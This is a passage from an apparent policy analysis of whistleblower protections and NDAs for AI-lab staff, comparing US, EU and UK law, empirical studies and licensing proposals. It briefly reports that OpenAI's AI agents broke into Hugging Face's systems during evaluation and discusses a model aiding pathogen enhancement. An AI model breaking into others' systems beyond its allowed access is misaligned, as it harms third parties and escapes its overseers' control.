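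Burnham's plan would help an AI researcher whose manager harassed her but, as he described it, would not help one who wants to report an unsafe model unless she was also the victim of a crime. Section 43J already goes further than his plan in protecting reports to regulators. Wynn-Williams's request is mainly about speaking to the public, which UK law protects only under stricter conditions.

### The biosecurity engineer's report under each law

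| Law | Who is protected | What they may report, and to whom | Effect on a contrary contract | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or the company | Developer may not enter into or enforce it | Employee in court, and the state through small fines |
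| New York's section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law and substantial dangers to the public, to a public body or the company | Not mentioned | Employee in court |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law, poor responses to substantial dangers, and security lapses, to officials, Congress or the company | Cannot waive the employee's rights | Employee, through the Labor Department and then in court |
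| EU directive, with the AI Act | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or the authorities | Cannot limit the employee's rights, and a necessary report breaches no duty of secrecy | Employee in national courts, with penalties set by each country |
| UK's section 43J | Workers, including former workers | Legal breaches and likely dangers to health or safety, to the employer or a listed regulator | Void so far as it bars the report | Worker, in a tribunal or court |

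In California, SB 53 almost certainly covers the biosecurity engineer, because her job is to assess such dangers. A model that helps someone make a pathogen more infectious could easily harm more than 50 people. Her employer's best reply is that the same instructions are available elsewhere, since SB 53 excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. She may have nothing to report if the model only repeats published papers, but a model that corrects a user's mistakes in the laboratory probably gives help that the papers don't.

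A product manager who reads her test results has less protection, since SB 53 probably doesn't count him as a covered employee. He would need to point to a violation of law. If the company earns more than $500 million a year and its published framework commits it to withholding such a model, releasing the model violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects his report. If the framework is vague, he would have no violation to cite.

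New York law would protect both of them from retaliation, although neither could be sure in advance that a court would set the NDA aside. The federal bill would also protect them if Congress passed it. The managers' decision to release the model despite her warning looks like a failure to respond appropriately. But if they had added a filter to block the most dangerous questions, she would have to explain why she reasonably thought it wasn't enough.

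In Dublin, she would first have to show that the company had probably failed to mitigate a systemic risk under the AI Act. That should be possible if it had released the model in Europe with no safeguards. In London, she wouldn't have to show any breach, but she would have to choose carefully whom to tell.

Protecting a report doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The NRC can order a nuclear plant's operator to fix a hazard that an inspector hears about, but the officials who receive the biosecurity engineer's report may only be able to pass it on.

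## How much of the silence comes from the contract

The biosecurity engineer might stay silent even if every restrictive clause in her contract were void, because she could still lose her job or not know which official to call. A ban on such clauses would help most if they are a major reason people stay silent, and the evidence on that is mostly indirect. Few researchers have counted reports to regulators, while more have studied how contracts affect people who change jobs or review their employers online.

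### Experiments with promises not to compete

The best experiments involve noncompetes, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor. Prescott and Starr told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. This changed what they believed and expected to do, but they took even unenforceable noncompetes into account when deciding about a new job. A lawyer's advice would probably have a similar effect on someone thinking of calling a regulator, easing some of the fear but not all of it.

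In a nationally representative survey of 11,500 people in the US workforce, those who had signed a noncompete often gave it as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer, even in states that don't enforce noncompetes.

People may act differently from how they answer a survey. *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill and Freiberg, reports a field experiment with two finance firms that covered about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The experiment randomly varied the pay, whether the contract included a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Removing the noncompete increased moves between competing employers by 30 to 57%. Many recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. An exit letter like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could likewise remind a departing employee of a promise she had forgotten.

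These percentages probably overstate how much a ban would increase reporting. A recruiter who is free of a noncompete can take a better job straight away, but an employee who is free to call a regulator gains little by doing so, except perhaps an award years later, and still has other things to fear.

### What workers disclosed after states narrowed NDAs

Beginning in 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines how this changed reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. The version published in 2026 uses millions of reviews, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Employers' average rating fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment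 rose by 24%. Workers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". They also became less likely to hide details about themselves, presumably because they feared retaliation less.

Negative information in Glassdoor reviews increased most in industries where NDAs were more common, which suggests the agreements had been holding some of it back. But the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the effect can't all come from the contracts. The reviews were also public, and someone who will complain about a manager online may not want to talk to a government investigator.

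Two findings address the question more directly. The 2022 version of the study reported a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on how the same kind of law affects hiring, cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues that found a "substantial increase" in whistleblower-prompted inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. This is probably the best evidence that narrower NDAs bring more reports to a regulator. But unlike a worker who reports an unguarded machine, the biosecurity engineer has no familiar hazard to point to and no agency with the power to inspect it.

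Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that news about companies also increased and became more negative in tone after states weakened NDAs. They acknowledge that journalists may have looked harder for stories once the laws passed.

Publicity can increase reports without any change to a contract. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that tips to OSHA rose by about 15% at nearby facilities after the agency announced enforcement against an employer. The effect was larger in counties where employees had stronger protections. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries, so at least some evidently pointed to real problems.

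| Study | What changed | What followed | Who received the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott and Starr | Employees learned whether their noncompetes were enforceable | Beliefs and plans changed, but the clause still counted | Nobody (job changes) |
| Cowgill and Freiberg | Firms removed a noncompete | 30 to 57% more moves between competitors | Nobody (job changes) |
| Sockin and colleagues, 2026 version | Three states narrowed NDAs and strengthened protection from retaliation | Ratings down about 6%, mentions of harassment up 24% | The public |
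| Sockin and colleagues, 2022 version | The same laws | More work-related complaints | Federal agencies |
| Hostead and colleagues | States weakened NDAs | More corporate news, and more negative | The press |
| Cheng and colleagues | States restricted NDAs | "Substantial increase" in inspections prompted by whistleblowers | OSHA |
| Heese and Leonelli | OSHA publicized enforcement | About 15% more tips at nearby facilities | OSHA |

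There appears to be no comparable study of tips after the SEC's orders under Rule 21F-17. Business Law Today's *Don't Blow It* reports that the SEC received 4,218 tips in the 2016 fiscal year, over 40% more than in 2012. But the SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording only in April 2015, and it advertised large awards throughout the period, so the rise could have happened without any action on contracts.

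One in three US employees would not report misconduct for fear of negative consequences, according to the *Workplace Ethics Survey* by Outten & Golden, an employment law firm with some interest in the subject. The figure doesn't separate fear of a lawsuit over a contract from fear of dismissal. It also covers the general workforce, not AI staff specifically. AI staff have more money at stake than most workers, but many of them could also find another job more easily.

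### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Contract clauses played little visible part in the best-known recent dispute over what AI staff may tell outsiders. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

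OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the firings to METR.

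The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter. They denied doing anything improper in their contact with METR, and denied telling the news site The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. Each then gave a separate account of the reasons:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally, and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
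- Balesni had been arranging commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it. She said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

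The last two details about Balesni and Wang come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary whose three authors include people who help AI whistleblowers. It notes that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days before the firings. The accord commits companies to work with an independent evaluator, though President Trump called it only "morally binding".

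Both sides may be honest. OpenAI may have objected to how the researchers handled information, and the researchers may have believed that their jobs required them to share it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to guard that information, because it could help someone break in. But OpenAI hasn't shown publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair.

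The researchers' colleagues can't tell either, and that may matter more for future reports. Because OpenAI hasn't explained where the line was, an engineer who wants to stay on the right side of it is safest saying less to everyone outside the company. The letter argues that the firings are "chilling the open culture" of OpenAI. Nobody seems to have measured whether they are, and the people who wrote the letter have a stake in the answer.

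In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said, in an account repeated in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, that human resources had warned him for giving the board a memo about weak security after a major incident. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. If he is right, his trouble began with a report to his own company's directors, which no NDA would have forbidden.

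### Whether METR could count as a regulator

A rule that protects only reports to regulators would not have protected Korbak's communication with METR. METR is a private organization with no legal power over OpenAI, so Rule 21F-17, SB 53 and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act don't cover disclosures to it. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

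The researchers could still have a retaliation claim if OpenAI fired them for something else that the law protects. For example, SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns a manager about a catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could try to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and a real breach of its information policy would be useful evidence. Neither the claim nor this defense depends on the employment contract.

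In the week when the firings became public, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and federal regulators were reportedly investigating too. An employee who gave these officials evidence that OpenAI had broken the law would have had much stronger legal protection than one who gave the same evidence to METR. OpenAI's own policy permits such reports to officials.

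There are good arguments for protecting some communication with evaluators. METR's staff can understand a technical failure that a government lawyer might miss. If employees are afraid to answer an auditor's questions, the audit will depend on whatever the company chooses to reveal. Financial audits already have some protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids officers and directors to coerce or mislead outside accountants in order to make the company's financial statements misleading.

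Bullock's doubts still seem right about outside groups in general. Anyone can call an organization an AI safety group, and a public official has duties of secrecy and accountability that a private group may lack. A narrower rule could protect employees who in good faith answer questions from an evaluator the company has engaged. It would cover Korbak if his account of his job is correct, but it might not cover Balesni, whose work involved several companies and outside groups. OpenAI didn't need a contract clause to stop the conversation, so the rule would have to forbid dismissal as well as restrictive contracts.

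### The Google DeepMind complaints

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, the silence came from the contract itself. In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that staff wanted to be released from a lifetime ban on criticizing Google, which many had accepted as a condition of employment. They told the newspaper that the ban kept them from warning the public about the harms of AI. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause.

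Google replied that it had always encouraged "open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people after they left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee said Google would keep a clause it couldn't enforce "to basically intimidate people."

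That may be unfair to Google, since companies also leave old wording in place out of inertia. But the employee is right about the effect. Someone who signed in 2023 still has a contract that forbids criticism for life, and has to weigh it against a statement that Google could withdraw. A signed amendment would be better, as it would have been for OpenAI's former staff.

It isn't clear whether the clause exempts reports to the authorities. This matters less for staff in Britain than elsewhere, because section 43J voids the clause so far as it would stop a protected disclosure. A DeepMind researcher would still have to find a suitable regulator on the official list.

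Google's promise also seems to cover only criticism. It concerns a non-disparagement clause, which the press has mistakenly called an NDA, and dropping that clause would not free anyone to reveal confidential test results. A former researcher could call Google's safety testing poor but still get into trouble for publishing the results that show it, or perhaps for giving them to an outside evaluator.

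Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, distinguished the clause's effect from the fear of dismissal. She left in October over Google's work for the Israeli government and the US military. She had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but she said the risk of "being sued by Google is different", according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. The contract did not silence her, as she began speaking publicly before a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause. The clause may well have silenced less determined colleagues. Her case is about public criticism, and she doesn't appear to have been trying to reach a regulator.

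### Deterrents that outlast a void clause

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. Many states make an exception for firings that violate public policy, such as firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that workplace injuries fell substantially in states that adopted this exception. The result suggests that the threat of dismissal keeps real dangers hidden, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing and how much from compensation claims.

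Dismissal is also expensive for AI staff. An engineer who earns about $557,000 a year, the reported median for Anthropic's engineers, and sees a 10% chance of losing a year's pay has an expected loss of about $56,000. The hypothetical employee with $2 million of vested equity had a smaller expected loss, $45,000, after taking a lawyer's advice. An engineer who finds another job in a month would lose much less pay, but she would usually lose any unvested equity even without a forfeiture clause, because unvested equity normally depends on staying in the job.

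Laws against retaliation reduce this risk less than their wording suggests. Moberly found that in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, officials interpreted its protections strictly and sometimes misapplied them. The danger also begins before anyone contacts a regulator. *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, whose lead author represents whistleblowers, found that over 90% of retaliation cases across eight years involved employees who had reported internally. Most employees probably tell a manager first, so the figure doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier. But a rule about contact with regulators doesn't cover the stage at which many people are punished.

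Regulators usually want evidence, and an employee may have to break internal information policies to collect it, by opening files she doesn't normally use or copying them out of the company's systems. Her employer can then fire her for the copying and say it has no objection to the report. Charles Erhart's bank sued him over the documents he took, and it took him more than six years to win. SB 53 bans policies as well as contracts that prevent a covered report, which helps if a policy forbids contact with the attorney general. But a court is less likely to strike down an ordinary rule about who may open which files.

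Career prospects are harder to measure. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their managers often know one another. A researcher with a reputation for reporting her employer might not get an interview elsewhere, and she would struggle to prove why. But some companies value people who take safety seriously. Todor Markov, who accused OpenAI's chief executive of lying, was working for Anthropic when he repeated the accusation in court papers.

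Immigration status can make dismissal much worse. An engineer on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled foreign worker to an employer, generally has at most 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* links immigration enforcement to fewer worker complaints and worse workplace safety. That finding is only suggestive here, because well-paid AI engineers are not in the same position as workers who fear deportation raids. Still, an engineer with children at school in San Francisco may worry more about the 60-day limit than about any clause in her contract.

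Finally, an employee may not know who counts as a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, doesn't appear to be on the official list of bodies to which British workers can report, though a DeepMind researcher might reasonably assume that she can take a concern to it. In California, an engineer would have to work out whether a federal office that tests models but doesn't regulate anyone is a "federal authority". Someone who guesses wrong loses her protection, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal what she was planning.

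### What a ban could change by itself

A ban on restrictive clauses would probably increase reports to regulators modestly. If its effect resembled the 24% rise in mentions of harassment on Glassdoor, a company whose staff now send ten reports a year would produce about two more. This estimate is rough because the Glassdoor reviews were public and the laws behind the rise also strengthened protection from retaliation. The effect could be close to zero if nobody told employees about the ban, or larger at a company that threatened people's vested equity, as OpenAI did until 2024.

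The effect should be greatest for former employees. The company can no longer fire them, so the contract is often its main remaining leverage over them. They can also speak about years of work. But they are the most likely to miss a notice, and SB 53 doesn't mention them. A ban that leaves them out would lose much of its benefit.

Current employees would gain less from a ban on restrictive contract terms. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably have lost their jobs even if OpenAI's contracts had contained no restrictions. People in their position need effective protection from dismissal and a clear list of people they can safely talk to, and the ban would provide neither.

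Even so, two extra reports a year could be worth having if one of them concerned a model that could help cause an epidemic. The ban would also burden companies very little, because they could keep their NDAs for everything except reports to the authorities. Even if its effect is small, the ban is therefore worth adopting alongside other measures.

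## Whether an AI licence should void such agreements

Congress could ban restrictive clauses for every employer that works on AI, or it could attach the ban to a licence, as the NRC does for nuclear power. As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a licence for advanced AI, though the federal government has begun to decide when some models may be released to the public.

### Who needs permission to release a model

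On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration approved a broad launch in July.

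*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is critical of Trump, but the description seems fair. However, the rules are secret. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If the framework has a term about employment agreements, staff can't rely on it because they haven't been told about it.

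Developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports rather than licences, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission and manage systemic risks, but it doesn't require approval before release. China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many chatbots to the public. This process deals largely with the content of the chatbots' answers.

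Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, with approval required before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and a federal minimum that states can exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards.

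A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by requiring a permit for any work on "advanced" AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced development until a new regulator has rules and a way to review models, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

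Senate leaders are negotiating a narrower bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes.

| Proposal | Form | Government's power over models | Who would test them |
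|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Must approve them before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Sets standards and can block release | Government evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | House bill | Can block dangerous models | Independent organizations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | House bill | Must permit any advanced AI work | A new federal department |
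| Senate leaders' draft | Unpublished in September | Can block unsafe models, subject to a court challenge | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | Confidential | Can block only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Registered evaluators |

None of these proposals is known to include a rule on staff agreements. Hashim and colleagues mention none in their comparison of the first three, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mentioned none when they released their outline, though the full texts may contain one. The whistleblower bills are the federal proposals that clearly deal with such agreements, but they involve no licence. Any bill, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, lapses if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

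### What a licence would add

A licensing regulator bases its decisions largely on what applicants tell it. The testing engineer's company promised investors six weeks of safety tests, but the tests took one week. If the company also claims six weeks in a licence application, it is misleading the regulator directly, and the engineer can report this without finding out what investors heard. The regulator can also order the missing five weeks of tests, which the SEC can't.

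A regulator that hears only from a company may learn of an incident late. According to Koch, OpenAI did not disclose that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems until after Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. These cases don't show that a contract silenced anyone at OpenAI.

The biosecurity engineer, who found a dangerous model but no violation of law, would gain the most from a licence condition. The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.7(f), protects reports on any matter the NRC regulates, and an AI rule could protect reports on any danger the licence is meant to control. She would also know which official to call, and that official could hold back the model.

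Licensing also lets the regulator read a company's contracts before anyone complains. The NRC's parallel rule for enriched uranium and plutonium, eCFR's *§ 70.7 Employee protection*, also covers companies that have applied for a licence but don't yet hold one. They must post a notice of employees' rights within 30 days after the NRC formally accepts the application for review. An AI regulator could ask for the company's standard agreements in the same period and review them while the safety tests run.

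### Why a general statute should come first

A licence condition would not protect staff at companies that don't need a licence, such as small developers whose models fall below the threshold, and possibly suppliers and cloud providers. A law without licensing can leave a similar gap. The draft Great American AI Act applies its frontier rules only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would therefore be exempt from those rules even if its model were dangerous.

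A licence might also come too late to protect staff. The model that reached Hugging Face's systems was still undergoing evaluation. If a company needs a licence only to release a model, an engineer who sees something alarming during training might have no protection yet. Congress could fix this by licensing the developer instead of each model, but companies would probably resist that more.

Congress could also pass a general statute without first agreeing on licensing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover AI employers of any size and protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Federal law has used that test for government employees for decades, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

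A statute is also better suited to voiding these clauses because a licence is an arrangement between a company and a regulator, and the employee isn't part of it. The regulator can forbid the company to use a clause, but it can't void the clause unless a statute gives it that power. So if Congress wants these clauses to be void, it has to legislate, and it might as well cover everyone who works on AI. The licence can then require companies to look for the clauses and tell people about them, which a statute does poorly.

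### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Who must act | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the clause | Regulator finds it and penalizes the company | Inspectors' time | The clause stays on paper until someone finds it |
| Declare it void | Employee relies on the law, and a court applies it if the company sues | Very little | The employee has never heard of the law |
| Require a carve-out | Company's lawyers rewrite the forms | A few hours for each form | It names too few agencies, or sits far from the threat |
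| Notify past signers | Company or regulator writes to them | Tracing former staff | The letter goes astray, or the reader doesn't trust it |
| Require certification | A named executive signs after a search | A search every year | The executive signs without checking |
| Make the licence depend on compliance | Regulator delays, suspends or revokes it | Possibly a late product | The regulator never dares to use the power, or abuses it |

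California's experience with noncompetes shows why voiding a clause isn't enough. The state has refused to enforce most noncompetes since the nineteenth century, but employers kept putting them in contracts because a void clause carried no penalty and might still deter someone. A law that took effect in January 2024 made it unlawful to include a noncompete in a contract. It also gave employers until February 14 to notify current staff, and former staff employed since the start of 2022, individually and in writing that their noncompetes were void.

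That law combined three of the tools, and an AI rule should too, since a ban does little for an employee who hasn't heard of it.

Requiring executives to certify their companies' agreements is more doubtful. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Few executives will read every severance form themselves, just as Sam Altman may never have read page 51 of the agreement that let OpenAI cancel vested equity. But an executive who faces a personal penalty will probably make someone else read them, which is the purpose of the certificate. A fine would be enough, since prison seems excessive for a faulty template agreement.

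### A model condition

If Congress gave it the force of law, the following wording would apply to current and former employees, contractors and approved evaluators in any country.

1. No agreement or policy may prevent, restrict, penalize or discourage a report about a possible breach of law or of this licence, or about a danger to the public from the company's AI. The report may go to the licensing authority or to another public authority that the person reasonably believes can deal with it.
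2. Nobody needs the company's permission to report, or has to tell the company about a report.
3. The company may not ask anyone to give up a reward for reporting. It may not cancel or withhold anyone's pay or shares, or keep anyone out of a share sale, because of a report.
4. Any term that conflicts with points 1 to 3 is void to that extent. The rest of the agreement stands, and the person who signed keeps what the company gave in return.
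5. A report may include confidential information that the person reasonably believes is necessary to show the problem. Nobody may copy a model's weights for a report. The authority can inspect them at the company.
6. Every confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement must state these rights. The company must also send them to everyone who has already signed one.
7. A named executive must certify each year that the company has searched its agreements and corrected any that break this condition.

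The table applies the condition to five common terms.

| Term | Result | What the company may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent to speak to outsiders | Void for reports to authorities, under points 1 and 2 | Consent for talking to competitors or the press |
| Award waiver | Void under point 3 | A release of the employee's own claims against the company |
| Non-disparagement | Void for reports, under point 1 | A ban on public criticism, where other law allows one |
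| Forfeiture of equity for any breach | The company can't apply it to a report, under point 3 | Forfeiture for selling secrets to a rival |
| Secrecy of the agreement | Void as far as it hides the agreement from an authority, under point 1 | Secrecy about the size of a settlement |

Prior consent is the easy one. KBR's witness form would have failed on both points.

Point 3 mentions rewards separately because a company could argue, as Foot Locker might have, that an award waiver doesn't restrict reporting. The word "discourage" probably covers such waivers already, but being explicit does no harm. The condition would also cover rewards from agencies other than the SEC, such as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Internal Revenue Service, which run their own award programs.

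This condition's treatment of non-disparagement agreements will disappoint some people, because Google DeepMind's staff want to warn the public and it wouldn't free them to do so. Speech to the press raises other arguments about secrecy and accountability, which an AI licence doesn't have to settle.

A licence condition that voids these agreements might not protect employees' equity. OpenAI's old agreement let the company decide who could take part in a share sale, without giving reasons. Such a clause doesn't mention reports, so the condition would not void it, and an employee shut out of a sale would have to prove why. If someone loses equity or access to a sale after making a report, Congress should therefore require the company to prove that it would have done the same anyway. SB 53 already requires this for other kinds of punishment.

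The secrecy result depends on employees knowing that they can send the agreement itself to an authority. A regulator should say so in the notice, because the agreement is often the easiest evidence to supply.

### Trade secrets and model weights

AI companies have trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and they will object that staff would hand these secrets to officials who can't protect them. US law accepted part of this risk in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents in a lawsuit or similar proceeding if they are filed under seal, so that the public can't read them.

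Someone who sues over retaliation for such a report may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. The Act doesn't excuse breaking into files they had no right to open.

Employers must give notice of this immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information. The contract may refer to a policy set out elsewhere. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages for deliberate and malicious theft, which can be twice the actual loss. For example, a company that proved a $1 million loss could win up to $3 million plus fees if it had given notice, but only $1 million if it had not.

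That is a mild penalty for a company that mainly wants to deter reporting, since it loses nothing unless it goes to court and wins. Kohn's law firm listed the Act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements might violate, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). Even if OpenAI omitted the notice, it would have given up only part of what it could win from an employee.

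The immunity has other gaps. It applies only when someone suspects a violation of law, and the biosecurity engineer doesn't. It covers trade secret claims but doesn't mention breach of contract, so a company might sue over the NDA instead. It also may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's case against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because he hadn't yet established the facts the immunity depends on.

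Point 5 of the model condition closes the first two gaps by extending the protection to dangers that break no law and applying it to contracts as well as trade secrets. A court could dismiss more cases at the start if the company had to show that the information was unnecessary, but point 5 doesn't guarantee an early end to a lawsuit.

Model weights need stricter treatment because someone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards, and a government mailbox is an attractive target for spies. But an engineer rarely needs to send weights to show that a model is dangerous. She can describe the test, give the results and tell the authority which model to inspect. Under the SAFE AI Act, she could talk to a government evaluator in the same building without sending any files out of it. Her colleagues might see them talking, though, so she would still need a private channel.

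Test results can also be hazardous. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious is evidence, but it also contains the instructions. Before it issues its first licence, the authority should publish a secure way to send such material. It should also tell people to describe a transcript first and send it only if asked.

### Privilege, internal reports and weak tips

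The model condition should borrow the SEC's exception for privileged communications, so that companies can still speak frankly to their lawyers. The exception is narrower than companies sometimes suggest, because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. An engineer can therefore report that a test failed, even though she can't pass on her company's legal memo about it.

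A company might respond by having its lawyers commission the safety tests, so that it can claim the results are privileged. In a 2020 case about a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. An AI regulator could avoid this dispute by listing the tests that a licence requires and stating that their results are never privileged.

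Another objection is that staff will go straight to the government with problems that a manager could fix quickly. This is a real drawback, especially for a small fault in a model already in use. The NRC responded by protecting reports to the employer too, and an AI law should do the same. People mostly prefer to tell a manager first if they think it is safe.

Staff may have reason to doubt that reporting internally is safe. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a law that forced staff to report internally first would make them risk dismissal before they had any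 contact with an official.

Voiding these agreements is unlikely to bring a regulator more tips than it can read. If five licensed companies each produced 100 tips a year, ten times the figure used earlier for a single company, the regulator would receive about ten a week. A few people could sort them, even if most were mistaken or trivial. By comparison, the SEC received 4,218 tips in its 2016 fiscal year.

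Restrictive contracts are a poor way to screen out unfounded reports, because they deter people who are afraid of losing money, whether or not they have good evidence. Requiring reporters to have a reasonable belief in their claims is a better screen, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Managers may still worry that poor performers will file a report to make themselves impossible to fire. Under the NRC's rule, however, reporting does not make an employee immune from dismissal "for legitimate reasons", and the protection against retaliation doesn't extend to someone who deliberately caused a violation without being told to.

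### Settlements and believable sanctions

Companies pay for promises of silence, so a ban may lower what departing staff can get. If an engineer would receive $200,000 with such a promise and $180,000 without it, the ban costs her $20,000. She can still settle her own claims and keep the amount secret, which is probably most of what the company wants. If the company would pay far more than $20,000 for her silence towards a regulator, it very likely knows of something the regulator should hear about, and the people a dangerous model could harm would get none of the money.

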